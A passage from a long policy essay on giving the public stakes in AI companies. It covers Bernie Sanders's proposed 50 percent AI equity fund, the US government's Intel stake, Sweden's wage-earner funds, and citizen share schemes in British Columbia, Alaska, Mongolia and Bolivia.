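Suppose the fund owns half of a company worth $200 billion, and the company raises $50 billion from new investors. The company is now worth $250 billion, and the fund still owns half, or $125 billion. The new investors must receive shares worth the $50 billion they paid. That leaves $75 billion for the earlier private owners, who had $100 billion before. They have in effect paid the fund 50 cents for every dollar raised, so companies would have a strong reason to borrow instead.

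Young companies would face the tax when they grew past the threshold. If a start-up worth $5 billion had AI sales just under $200 million, its shareholders would lose half their holding once it made a few more sales. Investors would take this into account before putting in any money, so the tax differs from the unexpected, unrepeatable one that Korinek and Lockwood found least harmful in theory.

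Companies could not easily avoid the tax by leaving the country. A foreign company that bought an American AI company would count as American for tax purposes if the American company's old shareholders owned more than half of the buyer, or if the managers and a significant part of the business stayed in the United States. A company that underpaid would owe enough extra shares to bring the fund's stake to 60 percent.

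#### Splitting up the companies

Companies that combine AI with other business would have 90 days to separate the two, so that the public would own half of only the AI business. SpaceX, for example, would have to split off xAI. The separated businesses could not share directors, lend to each other or own each other's shares.

Read literally, the same rule would stop any company with another line of business from holding shares in an AI company. Amazon and Google would have three months to dispose of their stakes in Anthropic, which are worth about $308 billion at the offer price, more than three times what Anthropic raised in its flotation. Buyers would also know that the fund was about to receive half the company, so they would probably pay very low prices.

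#### The commission and its votes

Seven commissioners would manage the fund and cast its votes. The Senate majority leader would draw up lists of candidates for four seats and the speaker of the House for three. The president would choose from the lists, and the Senate would confirm the choices. The commission would include people with experience of labour, large funds, AI, privacy and public safety. Commissioners would have to sell any AI shares and could not work for an AI company for five years after leaving.

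The commission would elect as many directors to each company's board as its shareholding allowed. These directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could put these goals ahead of the company's profits, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

Fifty percent is enough to block any decision that needs a majority, but not enough to pass one if every other shareholder votes against it. In practice many shareholders don't vote, so the commission would usually win. If a company has several classes of share, the fund must receive half of each class. This seems to mean that Anthropic would have to issue a second Class F share, matching the founders' single one, and a second Class T share, matching the trust's. The commission and the trustees would then have equal votes in electing the majority of the board,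 and the bill does not specify who would break a tie.

#### Finding the cash

The bill authorises Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's average market value each year, which Sanders estimates at about $350 billion. Cameron argued that a fund cannot pay out that much and also keep its votes, because it would have to sell shares. The bill bars payouts that would require selling shares, and Roll Call reports that Sanders expects the money to come from dividends.

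But a company must pay the same dividend to its private shareholders. To provide $350 billion for the fund, the companies would have to distribute about $700 billion a year. Several of the best known are losing money, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable. The early payments would therefore almost certainly be much smaller than the $1,000 a person his office has promised.

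### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

Sanders had no cosponsors when he introduced the bill, and the Republicans who controlled Congress were never likely to pass it. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so he would have to reintroduce it. Sanders and Altman had met for nearly an hour in June. *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that Altman supported public equity but rejected a 50 percent stake, and that he did not commit himself on the industry's election spending, which Sanders also raised.

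The talks with the administration have not produced a public agreement. Anthropic went public in November without giving the government a stake. A deal would probably need an act of Congress. In February 2025, Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, but DeHaven points out that a president cannot create one by executive order.

No government outside the United States appears to have a plan on the scale of Sanders's. Several own stakes in AI companies, but they bought them as ordinary investors. MGX, an investment company owned by Abu Dhabi, invested in OpenAI in 2024, Singapore's fund GIC has invested in Anthropic, and France's public investment bank holds shares in Mistral. The closest idea came from Lee Jae-myung, who suggested shortly before he became South Korea's president in 2025 that if the country produced a company like Nvidia, the public might own 30 percent of it.

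### How the government got a tenth of Intel

The CHIPS Act of 2022 gave the Commerce Department money to subsidise chip factories in the United States. The Biden administration awarded Intel billions of dollars but had paid only $2.2 billion when the Trump administration froze the rest in March 2025. Intel was in serious trouble and had lost nearly $19 billion the year before.

On 22 August 2025 Intel announced the terms of an agreement:

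- The government would release $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS grants and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips.
- In return it would receive 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, or 9.9 percent of the company.
- It would have no board seat and no special access to information, and would vote with Intel's board on nearly everything.
- It could buy another 5 percent at $20 a share within five years, but only if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip factories.

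Court documents have since shown how the offer reached Intel. Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, then asked him for a tenth of the company at an Oval Office meeting. According to *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by *WIRED*, a Commerce Department lawyer then told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The lawyer accepted that the board could refuse, but warned of consequences he could not predict. The directors recorded that they found the terms unattractive, and approved them two days later. Intel's lawyers say that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate payment of the grants.

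#### What the stake is worth

At Intel's closing price on 27 November 2026, the shares were worth close to $25 billion, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). That is about $16 billion more than the grants. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone*, calculates that the stake was worth $61 billion on 22 June and $24 billion by early November. Intel's shares fell 29 percent in one day in October. A fund that had promised citizens a fixed sum based on June's price would have struggled to pay it by autumn.

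Whether the government really paid $8.9 billion for its stake depends on what would otherwise have happened to the grants. Trump said the government paid nothing, because it had already promised the money. If so, the whole $25 billion is profit, taken from Intel's other shareholders through dilution. But the government also gave up its firmest guarantee that Intel would build the factories the subsidy was meant to pay for. *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* (Harrell 2025) cites a company filing showing that, under the deal, the Commerce Department treated Intel's obligations under the CHIPS grant as discharged, as far as the law allowed.

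The result looks good mostly because Intel's share price rose. The government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors during the financial crisis and lost roughly $10 billion when it sold its shares, according to Fortune (2025).

#### Whether it was legal

The CHIPS Act neither mentions equity nor forbids it. In 2022 Sanders and Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed an amendment that would have required the Commerce Department to take shares, or rights to buy shares, in the companies it subsidised, but the Senate never adopted it. Harrell thinks the government's best argument is a clause that lets the department make grants, contracts and "other transactions" on terms it considers appropriate. He considers it expansive but plausible to read this clause as allowing equity stakes. The LPE Project, a network of legal scholars, argues that Congress authorised the department to give grants but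 not to exchange them for equity.

Another obstacle is a 1945 law that bars agencies from acquiring a corporation to act as an agency without specific permission from Congress. Harrell thinks the law matters less for a minority stake. The courts might also require clear authorization from Congress for a step of such economic importance.

Harrell expected few lawsuits because a company that has agreed to a deal is unlikely to challenge it, but he noted that a shareholder might. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, sued over its deal in March 2026, and a federal judge in Delaware is due to hear the case on 10 December. The Justice Department argues that the CHIPS Act allows the deal. The ruling could affect many other deals, because the administration has bought stakes in about 30 companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration’s Dealing in Companies Is on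 Shaky Ground*.

The AI laboratories have no comparable unpaid grants that the government could convert into shares, but they do need its permission to release and export models. The administration has already charged for export permission. Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales in China in return for export licences.

### Choices in designing a stake

| | OpenAI's offer | Sanders's bill | Intel |
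| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size | 5% of each leading laboratory | 50% of each class of share | 9.9% |
| How the state gets it | Companies volunteer | A tax paid in new shares | Unpaid grants become shares |
| Votes | Not settled | The commission casts them | Almost always with the board |
| Board seats | Not settled | As many as the votes can win | None |
| Manager | Not settled | Seven commissioners | Commerce Department |
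| If the company issues more shares | Not settled | The fund keeps 50% | The stake shrinks |

A voluntary transfer is quicker than a tax and less likely to end up in court. But the Intel case shows that a transfer can be voluntary in name only when the government controls a company's money or licences. A company that gives up shares under such pressure will also expect something in return, and the public may never learn what. Congress debates a tax in the open, but the tax must survive the charge that it is really a seizure of property. The Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes property but not when it collects a tax, and libertarian critics call the Sanders bill an unconstitutional seizure.

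Voting rights may matter little in a small stake. Musk controls SpaceX and Anthropic's founders always have a majority of its general vote, so a government with 5 percent of the ordinary shares could not change a decision at either company. The government would lose little by accepting non-voting shares and asking for more of them.

A "golden share" gives the government influence over particular decisions without a large holding. The administration obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025, when it allowed a Japanese company to buy the steelmaker. That share reportedly gives the government a permanent say over matters such as moving the company abroad, cutting planned investment and relocating jobs. A golden share in an AI laboratory could cover a move abroad or a change in its safety rules. It would bring in no money, so it would address concentrated power but not concentrated wealth.

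The choice of managers decides who holds the votes. Under the Sanders bill, the president could dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and no more than four of the seven could belong to one party. But congressional leaders would have to consult the minority party on only five of the seats, and the five-year terms are not staggered, so one president could replace the entire commission at about the same time. Courts may not uphold the limits on dismissal either. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump keep two members of independent boards, who had similar protections, out of office while they challenged their removal.

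### Can a government regulate what it owns?

The most common objection to public stakes is that a government that earns money from a company will regulate it less strictly. Suppose officials hold back a new model for safety reasons and its maker, worth $852 billion, loses a tenth of its value. The public would lose $4.3 billion if it owned 5 percent of the company and $42.6 billion if it owned 50 percent. Voters would notice if a new rule cut the value of Sanders's fund by a tenth, because the fund would lose $700 billion and its yearly payout would fall by $35 billion.

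The government already takes 21 percent of company profits in tax, so a 5 percent stake in the remaining profit would add only about a fifth to its share. However, OpenAI may pay no profit tax for years because of its losses, whereas its share price would react to news the same day. A president can also boast about a share price, as Trump did on 2 July, when Intel's shares were still near their peak and he said that the government had made "60 or $70 billion in eight months".

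The German state of Lower Saxony holds a fifth of the votes in Volkswagen, and the state's premier, Stephan Weil, sat on the company's supervisory board when its diesel emissions scandal broke in 2015. Two years later, the press revealed that his office had sent Volkswagen a draft of his speech to the state parliament about the scandal so that the company could check it. Weil said that this had made no difference to his criticism, but few companies get to review a government's statement about their misconduct in advance.

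#### Using the votes for politics

David Sacks, a technology investor and former AI adviser to Trump, has the opposite worry, that the government will control the companies too much. He joked that he could almost support the Sanders plan as a "stupidity tax" on AI executives who had frightened the public, but he objects that government ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that has already begun (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). A government that controlled AI could rewrite history, watch its citizens and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. Sacks fears that it would use these powers against conservatives, but anyone who expects to lose an election at some point has the same reason to worry.

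A small or nonvoting stake should reduce this danger, which grows with the number of votes, but restrictions on voting do not limit the government's power over other companies. Intel's government shares carry almost no independent vote, yet the administration still helped the company look for customers. The lawyer who presented the offer had told Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, and the help he was offering depended on that power.

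#### The safeguards in the bill

Sanders's bill would require the commission to publish all its votes each quarter and bar it from using them to coordinate competing companies. The fund could not rescue a failing AI company, although Congress could still do so with other money.

Publishing the votes is probably the most useful of these, since outsiders could check them against the commission's goals. But the five goals are so broad that a commissioner could defend almost any vote under one of them, and the bill protects the fund's directors from lawsuits when they act on those goals. A shareholder who suspected that a decision about "worker welfare" was a favour to a politician's allies would have nowhere to take the complaint.

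Even with a ban on coordination, a fund that owns half of two competing laboratories would earn more if they competed less. If one cuts its prices to take customers from the other, the fund gains less on the first than it loses on the second, because the lower prices reduce their total profit. The commission would need to care more about fair competition than about the size of the payout, but citizens would mostly see the payout.

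As a more general remedy, Congress could decide, before officials negotiate the next deal, when the government may own shares and how it must handle them. Harrell suggests doing this through a modern version of the 1945 law. Congress could also ban the use of public money to buy shares unless a law specifically allows it.

#### The case for owning anyway

In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026), Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, argue that these critics should instead ask whether the public will have any say in how a handful of companies reshape work and public debate. They fault the Trump administration for making its deals with almost no public discussion, but not for owning shares. Governments across Europe and Asia own parts of large companies, and Wilkins and Tucker credit this public ownership with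 keeping jobs from moving abroad, citing examples such as Volkswagen, Renault and British Steel.

Supporters of public stakes are right that public ownership is ordinary in much of the world, and that leaving everything to private owners also puts power in a few unelected hands. But their examples support a narrower claim. A local government and its voters can easily judge whether to keep a car factory open, and the government's interest as an owner often matches the public's. With AI, the hard decisions are about delaying or restricting a profitable product, where those two interests conflict.

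### Building public AI instead

Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security expert, share the senator's aims but would pursue them separately. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026), they argue that public ownership of shares makes corporate influence over the government more likely, because fund managers who had profited from Nvidia would support its chip sales as keenly as any private investor. They point out that Norway's dependence on oil companies has held back its climate policy. In their view, AI billionaires are so open to the idea because they expect to get back more in favourable policy than they give up in shares.

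They would raise the money through taxes, such as Warren's proposed levy on data centres' energy use. To influence how AI develops, they would have public institutions build and run their own models, which they call an AI Public Option. Private models would then have to be at least as good or as trustworthy as the public one to win customers. Their example is Apertus, a language model that Swiss universities and public servants trained on a public supercomputer, using suitably licensed data. It performs far worse than the leading commercial models, but its makers are much more open about how they built it.

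A public AI model could hold down prices and profits, which would limit AI fortunes without seizing them. But a weaker model would compete only for tasks that don't need a strong one, and a government that wanted to match the best models would have to compete with companies like Anthropic, which has committed roughly $900 billion, mostly to computing. A tax on energy would raise money, but AI companies could pass much of it on to their customers, and it wouldn't change who owns them.

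A public model would not entirely remove the conflict of interest either, because the government would be setting rules for its own competitors. Sacks's fear of a central government AI also applies more directly to a model the state runs than to public shares in a private AI company. The Swiss partly addressed this by giving the work to universities and publishing the model for anyone to use.

### Sweden's wage-earner funds

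Sweden came closer than any other rich democracy to putting its large companies under collective ownership by law. Its main trade union confederation proposed the idea, having bargained for equal pay for equal work across the economy. This raised wages at weak companies, but the most profitable ones paid their workers less than they could have afforded, and their shareholders kept the difference.

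Rudolf Meidner, an economist at the confederation, worked out a remedy with two colleagues, and the unions adopted it at their congress in 1976. Larger companies would issue new shares every year worth 20 percent of their profits and give them to funds that the unions controlled. No cash would leave the company, and the funds would never sell the shares. If a company's yearly profit is a fraction *r* of its value, the original owners' part of it after *t* years is

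1/(1 + 0.2*r*)^*t*.

The funds would own half the company after 35 years if profits were 10 percent of its value, and after about 18 years if profits were 20 percent.

This was much gentler than taking 50 percent in 90 days, and it left time for about a dozen elections. The Social Democrats, the unions' political allies, lost power in 1976 after 44 years in government, though a dispute over nuclear energy probably mattered more than the funds. They spent the next six years scaling the plan back to something they could defend. Business organisations campaigned hard against it, and on 4 October 1983 tens of thousands of people marched through Stockholm in protest.

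The Social Democrats returned to office in 1982, and in December 1983 parliament passed a law that kept little of Meidner's scheme. It created five regional funds, which bought shares on the stock market with money from a 20 percent tax on profits above a threshold and a small payroll charge. No fund could hold more than 8 percent of the votes in a listed company, and payments into the funds were to stop in 1990. Even the finance minister, Kjell-Olof Feldt, disliked the result, and during the debate a press photographer caught him writing a rhyme that called the funds crap.

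The funds behaved much like other investors and came to own only a few percent of the stock market. In 1991 a centre-right coalition under Carl Bildt won the election after promising to abolish the funds, and it did so within months.

Employers had fought the plan throughout, and it had few strong defenders. Swedish workers never received shares or payments of their own, so they lost nothing they could see when the funds were abolished. Many voters disliked the prospect of union officials running the country's companies more than they disliked the existing owners. The slow build-up made the plan seem moderate, but it also left the funds small when their opponents took office.

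Bildt's government put much of the money into independent foundations that finance scientific research, instead of returning it to the companies. It chose this legal form partly so that a later Social Democratic government could not easily take the money back. The Social Democrats won again in 1994 but did not revive the funds, and the foundations still pay for Swedish research.

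## Giving citizens shares of their own

Universal basic capital, unlike Sweden's wage-earner funds, would give every person income-producing assets of their own, either instead of cash or alongside it. The government would have to decide whether people may sell them. If sales are allowed, poor households could sell early and cheaply, as many Russians did with their vouchers. But a ban on sales would leave the shares without a market price, making it harder to tell how well the managers are doing.

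### Control over the capital

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks remedies for the concentration of wealth that full automation could cause, according to how much control over capital they give ordinary people. Voluntary gifts from the rich give the least. Next is universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, under which citizens influence companies only by electing politicians who tax and regulate them. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state can also vote as a shareholder, and it collects dividends wherever a company moves. Personal shares give citizens the votes and dividends directly.

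The top-ranked idea is deliberately extreme. Each citizen would own some equipment and a switch to turn it off, so that owners could withhold machines as strikers withhold labour. Trammell and Ho admit this may sound cartoonish.

They care about control because cash payments last only as long as the people in power choose to keep making them. But they are not sure this is a serious weakness, since rich countries have paid pensions to the elderly and disabled for generations, even though employers do not much value their labour. The middle of the ranking is also uncertain, because a public fund with a large block of votes might influence a company more than millions of people with a few shares each.

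Even if capital is safer than a promise of cash, a government could hand out cash and let people buy shares with it. Trammell and Ho give reasons why it might not want to. People used to living on wages may save too little. Concentrated ownership could give a few people too much political power, harming everyone else. A large fund can also invest in private companies and vote its shares more cheaply than millions of small savers can.

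These reasons point to different rules on selling. Someone worried about bad saving habits might ban sales for a few years, until people have some experience as owners. Someone worried about concentrated power should care more about who buys the shares than when people sell them. And if the main advantage is the low cost of investing on a large scale, the government could keep the shares in a common fund instead of handing them out.

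Governments have tried most of these rules.

| Scheme | What each person got | Could they sell? | Who could vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alaska Natives, 1971 | 100 shares in a regional corporation, and often 100 in a village one | Not unless the corporation's shareholders vote to allow it | Native shareholders |
| British Columbia, 1979 | Five shares worth $6 each | Yes | Holders of at least 100 registered shares |
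| Bolivia, 1996–97 | A yearly payment in old age, from half-stakes in former state firms | No | Two private pension managers |
| Mongolia, from 2011 | 1,072 shares in a coal company | Only to the state, in 2012 | Mainly the state, as majority owner |

### British Columbia's five free shares

In 1979 the government of British Columbia put several forestry companies, a stake in a gas pipeline and some oil and gas rights into a new company. Any Canadian who had lived in the province for a year could apply for five free shares, and could buy up to 5,000 more at $6 each. About 2 million people, or 86 percent of the population, took the free shares, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The 'privatization' of a British Columbia corporation*. Before that, only about 60,000 people in the province owned shares of any kind.

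The free shares made up only about a tenth of the company. About 128,000 people, fewer than one for every 15 who received free shares, paid $487.5 million for roughly 80 million more, an average of about $3,800 per buyer. Ownership was therefore concentrated from the start, without anyone having to buy poorer recipients' shares.

The recipients also had no vote. Their free shares came as bearer certificates, which belong to whoever holds the paper. The province's *Resource Investment Corporation* (1979) statute did not count these as voting shares, and a holder needed 100 shares to register. In the British Columbia Legislature's *1979 Legislative Session* (1979), an opposition member attacked the minister's argument that giving everyone a vote would be administratively impractical. The government had kept more than 4 million shares but chose not to interfere, and the company's president said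 he ignored the government as a shareholder.

The managers could therefore spend the buyers' money largely as they liked. In 1980 they paid $672 million for two-thirds of a coal company, borrowing more than half the money from banks. Critics said the price was too high, though investment analysts defended it. The following spring, thousands of small shareholders a month were contacting the company, many to ask why it made a profit but paid no dividend.

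The shares reached $9 in early 1980, then fell below $4 by the autumn of 1982 and below $3 in 1984, according to BCBusiness' *1970s*. A share consolidation wiped them out in 1995, so five free shares had gone from $30 to $45 and then to nothing. High interest rates and a slump in forestry contributed to the fall, so weak oversight was probably not the only cause. People who sold in the first few months did best, unlike Russians who sold their vouchers early.

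### Alaska's shares that nobody can buy

The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971 settled the land claims of Alaska's indigenous peoples by giving about 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion to corporations in which they became shareholders. Shareholders could not sell their shares for 20 years.

As 1991 approached, many Alaska Natives feared that outsiders would buy the shares and gain control of the land. Under U.S. Congress' *Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act Amendments of 1987* (1988), the ban on selling shares stays in force at each corporation until its shareholders vote to end it. Ending it takes a majority of all possible votes, not just those cast, so not voting has the same effect as voting to keep the ban. If 40 percent of the votes go unused, more than five-sixths of those cast must favour ending it.

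The law also stops holders from pledging shares for a loan and stops creditors from seizing them. Without that rule, a ban on sales would be easy to evade, as Russia's loans for shares showed. Holders may give shares to their children and certain other relatives. Heirs who are neither Alaska Natives nor descendants of Natives receive dividends but cannot vote.

Ronald Reagan's advisers wanted him to veto the extension. In *Enrolled Bill H.R. 278* (Bryan, 1988), a White House lawyer called it a paternalistic attempt to "save the Natives from themselves". She argued that it would make the shares less valuable and break the 1971 promise that owners could eventually sell at a fair price. A related memo warned that managers could escape the consequences of their own decisions by moving land from failing corporations into trusts. Officials also suspected that the bill's support came from the corporations'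 boards, not necessarily from ordinary members. The House passed the bill by 397 votes to 9, and Reagan signed it despite the advice.

The ban has worked as Congress intended. *Issuing New Stock in Ancsa Corporations* reports that all the corporations have remained private and that nobody can buy or sell their stock. *Regional Alaska Native Corporations* (2012), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that the 12 regional corporations based in Alaska had almost $8.2 billion in revenue in 2010. Their combined profits were about $368 million, or $3,300 for each of their 111,000 shareholders.

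The corporations owed part of that success to special advantages in winning federal contracts. Earnings per shareholder also varied widely. Arctic Slope, which has oil, earned nearly $15,000 per shareholder, while Sealaska earned about $700. The gap would probably have been wider without the 1971 law's requirement that each of the 12 corporations share 70 percent of its timber and mineral income with the others. A similar rule for AI companies would spread the winner's gains without anyone having to predict which company would win.

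Reagan's advisers were right to worry about oversight. At least two of the corporations went bankrupt in their first decades, and a 13th, for Alaska Natives living outside Alaska, has been largely insolvent since 2007. The corporations are exempt from federal securities law but must send shareholders "substantially all" the information that a listed company would. GAO could not tell whether they complied, because nobody had defined the phrase and no federal agency was checking. Shareholders can vote out the directors, but they cannot sell their shares and have no share price to help them spot problems.

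A ban on sales also leaves out people who arrive after the shares are issued. The original shares went only to Alaska Natives alive on 18 December 1971. By 2012, shareholders of five of the 13 regional corporations had voted to issue shares to people born later, which reduced their own part of the profits. The 1987 amendments also allow corporations to issue shares that lapse when the holder dies. If every newborn received such a share, each generation would own about as much per person as the last.

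### Mongolia's shares without a market

Mongolia began giving its citizens shares in the state company that mines Tavan Tolgoi, one of the world's largest deposits of coking coal, in 2011 to keep an election promise. Everyone born by 31 March of that year qualified for 1,072 shares at 933 tugrik apiece, or 1 million tugrik per person. GoGo Mongolia's *Earnings Per Share of Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi Stands at MNT 48* reports that the shares given away made up 14.75 percent of the company.

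The Moscow Times' *Every Mongolian Gains From IPO* (2011) said that Russians had sold their vouchers for pennies, vodka or flour, and described the challenge as avoiding a repeat. The government planned to list the company on the stock exchange, where holders could have sold their shares at a market price, but the listing was repeatedly delayed.

Shortly before the June 2012 election, the government instead offered to buy the shares back for 1 million tugrik, then about $760. According to a report on the Mongolian site assa.mn, more than half the country chose the cash, at a total cost of roughly a tenth of a year's national output. Critics objected that the mine badly needed the money.

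Most of those people apparently never got paid. In *Ж.Амарсайхан* (2026), an interview with Mongolia's public broadcaster МҮОНРТ, an official at the central securities depository recalled that elderly and disabled people had sold their shares in 2012. But there were still more than 2.5 million holders around 2020, according to Od's *Shares are of real value only when they can be traded*.

The company lost money until 2017, but it has paid dividends to people who kept their shares in several years since 2019. The dividend from its 2024 profits was 285,000 tugrik a person, or about $80 (Mongolian Stock Exchange, 2025). Of the 256,000 people who answered in the first two days when asked how they wanted to receive it, 243,000 took cash and 12,000 chose a savings fund (GoGo Mongolia, 2025). That fits Trammell and Ho's worry about saving, though poor people may just have needed the money.

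МҮОНРТ's *Төрийн өмчит компаниудын ногдол ашгийг иргэдэд хүртээх бодлого үр дүнгээ өгч эхэлж* (November 2026) reports that the company's chief executive promised to list its shares in the first half of 2027. Prime Minister N. Uchral said that citizens would then be able to trade their shares, give them away and leave them to their heirs, and he promised to raise the value of each share from 936 tugrik to 3,000.

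At 936 tugrik a share, a person's holding is still worth about 1 million tugrik, but the currency has fallen so far that this is only $280 at 2025 exchange rates. An elderly person who sold for $760 in 2012 did better than someone who kept their shares, unless the dividends were larger than they appear to have been. Meeting the prime minister's target would raise the value of the holding to about $900.

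Od argues that such shares have no real value until people can trade them. With a market price, citizens could see what a politician's careless statement had cost them and would have reason to demand proper accounts. He mentions another mining company that gave free, tradable shares to the residents of two districts. A stock exchange specialist told him that the residents seemed in no hurry to sell because they expected the price to rise. The shares were worth only about 65 million tugrik in total, so this is weak evidence about what people would do with a large sum.

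Because the shares could not be transferred, families also could not inherit them until June 2026, by which time more than 135,000 holders had died. Mongolia set aside no shares for people born after the cut-off date, so children now under 15 can own shares only by inheriting them.

Mongolia had also tried giving citizens cash. Ying Yeung and Stephen Howes, writing for the blog Devpolicy, found that payments from mining income reduced poverty and inequality. But politicians set the amounts during election campaigns, and the payments sometimes exceeded the state's mineral revenue, so the government had to borrow. In opinion polls, support for handing out mineral wealth directly fell from 25 percent to under 10 percent. It seems a government can misuse cash before an election much as it can misuse shares.

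### Bolivia kept the pension and lost the shares

In the 1990s Bolivia sold half of each of its main state companies to foreign investors, who had to put the purchase money into the company instead of paying it to the state. The government placed most of the remaining shares in a fund for the Bolivian people. Two private pension managers ran the fund, and its dividends were to pay for the Bonosol, a yearly payment to every Bolivian over 65 who had been an adult at the end of 1995.

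Brada, Graham and colleagues (1997), in *The Deepening of Market Based Reform*, explain that the designers didn't hand out the shares because a fund would stop poor people from quickly selling them and spending the money, and because professional managers could watch over the companies. Paul Reynolds of the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, expected the investors and pension managers to clash over who was in charge, and wondered what the managers would do when they needed to sell.

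The payments were the first problem. The original Bonosol was about $248, more than the companies' dividends could support, and the next government cut it to about $60 under another name. A later government restored it in 2003 at 1,800 bolivianos a year, or roughly $220. By October 2007 the scheme had paid about $688 million to 571,105 people, according to figures published by CEPAL, the United Nations commission for Latin America. Only 16 percent of recipients had a retirement pension.

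By then the fund had lost its most valuable shares. Many Bolivians resented foreign control of their gas, and voters had backed a revived state oil company in a 2004 referendum. Evo Morales won the presidency the next year. LatinFinance's *Bolivia Calls On Pension Funds To Hand Over Oil Shares* (2006) reported that in May 2006 his government told the pension managers to hand over the people's oil shares. The state paid nothing for them. It later nationalised several utilities and then the pension system, according to Top1000funds.

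Older Bolivians nevertheless ended up with more. The Renta Dignidad replaced the Bonosol in January 2008, according to HelpAge International's *Social Pensions in Bolivia* (2008). It began at 200 bolivianos a month, which over a year came to a third more than the Bonosol had paid, and people could claim it from the age of 60 instead of 65. Lloyd-Sherlock and Artaraz note in *Pension Reform in Bolivia* that the 2009 constitution guarantees a pension to older people.

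This counts against the view that capital is safer than cash. A new government seized the capital but increased the cash, because hundreds of thousands of voters received the payment and nobody held a certificate for the shares. Bolivia also had a gas boom and competitive elections at the time, and a government with less money or less fear of its voters might have taken both.

### Selling in year 1 or holding for 20 years

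Suppose a government gives each household $5,000 of shares in AI companies. So many people sell in the first year that the price drops by 30 percent, and a household that sells gets $3,500. It puts the money into an ordinary index fund that returns 5 percent a year. Another household keeps its shares and reinvests the dividends. The table shows what each household has after 20 years, ignoring tax.

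| Yearly return on the AI shares | Household that sold | Household that held |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The companies fail | $9,287 | $0 |
| 5 percent | $9,287 | $13,266 |
| 15 percent | $9,287 | $81,833 |

A household that holds its shares ends up with more than one that sells if the shares return more than about 3.1 percent a year. But the seller has a safe sum whatever the shares do, while the holder could lose most of the shares' value, as people in British Columbia did.

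The table assumes that the seller invests the money, but many sellers will need to spend it. Suppose the household sells its $5,000 of shares for $3,500 and pays off a credit card balance of that size at 20 percent interest. This saves $700 a year, while the shares would have earned $250 at a 5 percent return. The household makes up the $1,500 it lost to the low price in a little over three years. A ban on sales would force it to keep the shares while paying interest at four times the rate they return.

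AI complicates this, because selling shares that later rise does more harm than keeping shares that become worthless. If the shares return 15 percent a year for 20 years, AI has probably taken over a lot of paid work. A household that sold may then have no wages to rebuild its savings and no shares to fall back on. If the companies fail, the household that sold and the one that kept its shares probably both still have jobs. That is a better argument for discouraging sales than the claim that poor people are bad with money.

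A ban would also do less damage with AI companies than it did in Alaska or Mongolia. Anthropic's shares already trade on the stock exchange, so citizens' locked shares would have a visible price, and analysts and other investors would still watch the managers. If a company is unlisted, a government could list a small part of its shares and lock the rest. Mongolia's minerals law requires companies with strategic deposits to trade at least 10 percent of their shares on the exchange, but Od reports that nobody has enforced it.

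Governments could also let people sell their shares only to other citizens or a public fund, and limit how much anyone may hold. This would give households cash in an emergency and prevent the richest people from accumulating the shares. The fund would need plenty of cash, though, because people tend to want to sell at the same time, and buying the shares back can be very expensive, as it was in Mongolia.

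### Accounts for children and for exposed workers

The United States already has a scheme that locks up shares for years, called Trump Accounts, which Congress created in the tax law of July 2025. The Treasury deposits $1,000 for each American citizen born from 2025 to 2028 whose parent or guardian opens an account. Older children can have accounts too, but they don't get the deposit. Since July 2026, families and others have been able to add up to $5,000 a year, of which an employer can provide up to half.

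The money must go into low-fee funds that follow a broad index of mainly American shares. Normally nobody can withdraw any of it until the year the child turns 18. After that the account works much like an ordinary retirement account. Withdrawals are taxed, and those made before age 59½ usually also incur a penalty, except for purposes such as college or a first home.

These rules avoid some of the mistakes in the older schemes. The shares have a market price, a broad index spreads the risk better than one mine or one forestry company, and nobody can persuade a poor family to sell. But the accounts could widen the wealth gap between families. At a return of 5 percent, the $1,000 deposit grows to about $2,400 in 18 years. A family that also adds $5,000 every year would have about $143,000, nearly 60 times as much. Because a parent has to claim the deposit, some children will miss it, as 14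 percent of British Columbians missed their free shares.

Bessent's idea of putting AI companies' shares into these accounts would give everyone the same amount. If the 5 percent stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, worth about $138 billion, were split among the roughly 73 million Americans under 18, each would get about $1,900. Congress would probably have to change the investment rules first, since they don't allow single-industry funds or shares in individual companies. Citizens would also gain little control, because the managers of index funds cast the votes.

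Accounts for children would not help a 45-year-old who loses a job to AI. Axios reported that Anthropic has proposed "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens. "Pre-distributive" means giving people assets before incomes move apart, instead of taxing the winners afterwards. Officials would have to decide which jobs count as threatened. Programmers are among the most exposed, so they would get priority over cleaners, who are often paid less.

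These workers also have the most urgent reason to sell. A government could ban sales of the shares and let people take the dividends as cash, but at a payout of 4 percent a year, an account would have to hold $1.25 million to replace a $50,000 salary.

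## Running a public fund that lasts

A personal account needs to last only for its owner's lifetime, but a sovereign wealth fund, which a state owns and runs for public purposes, can also pay people who are not yet born if every government until then leaves enough in it. Zuckerman traces the idea to Texas, which set up a fund for schools in the mid-nineteenth century with money from land sales. In the 1950s, Kuwait set up a fund with oil money and Kiribati did so with phosphate money. Sovereign wealth funds now manage more than $15 trillion, according to DW, roughly four times as much as during the 2008 financial crisis.

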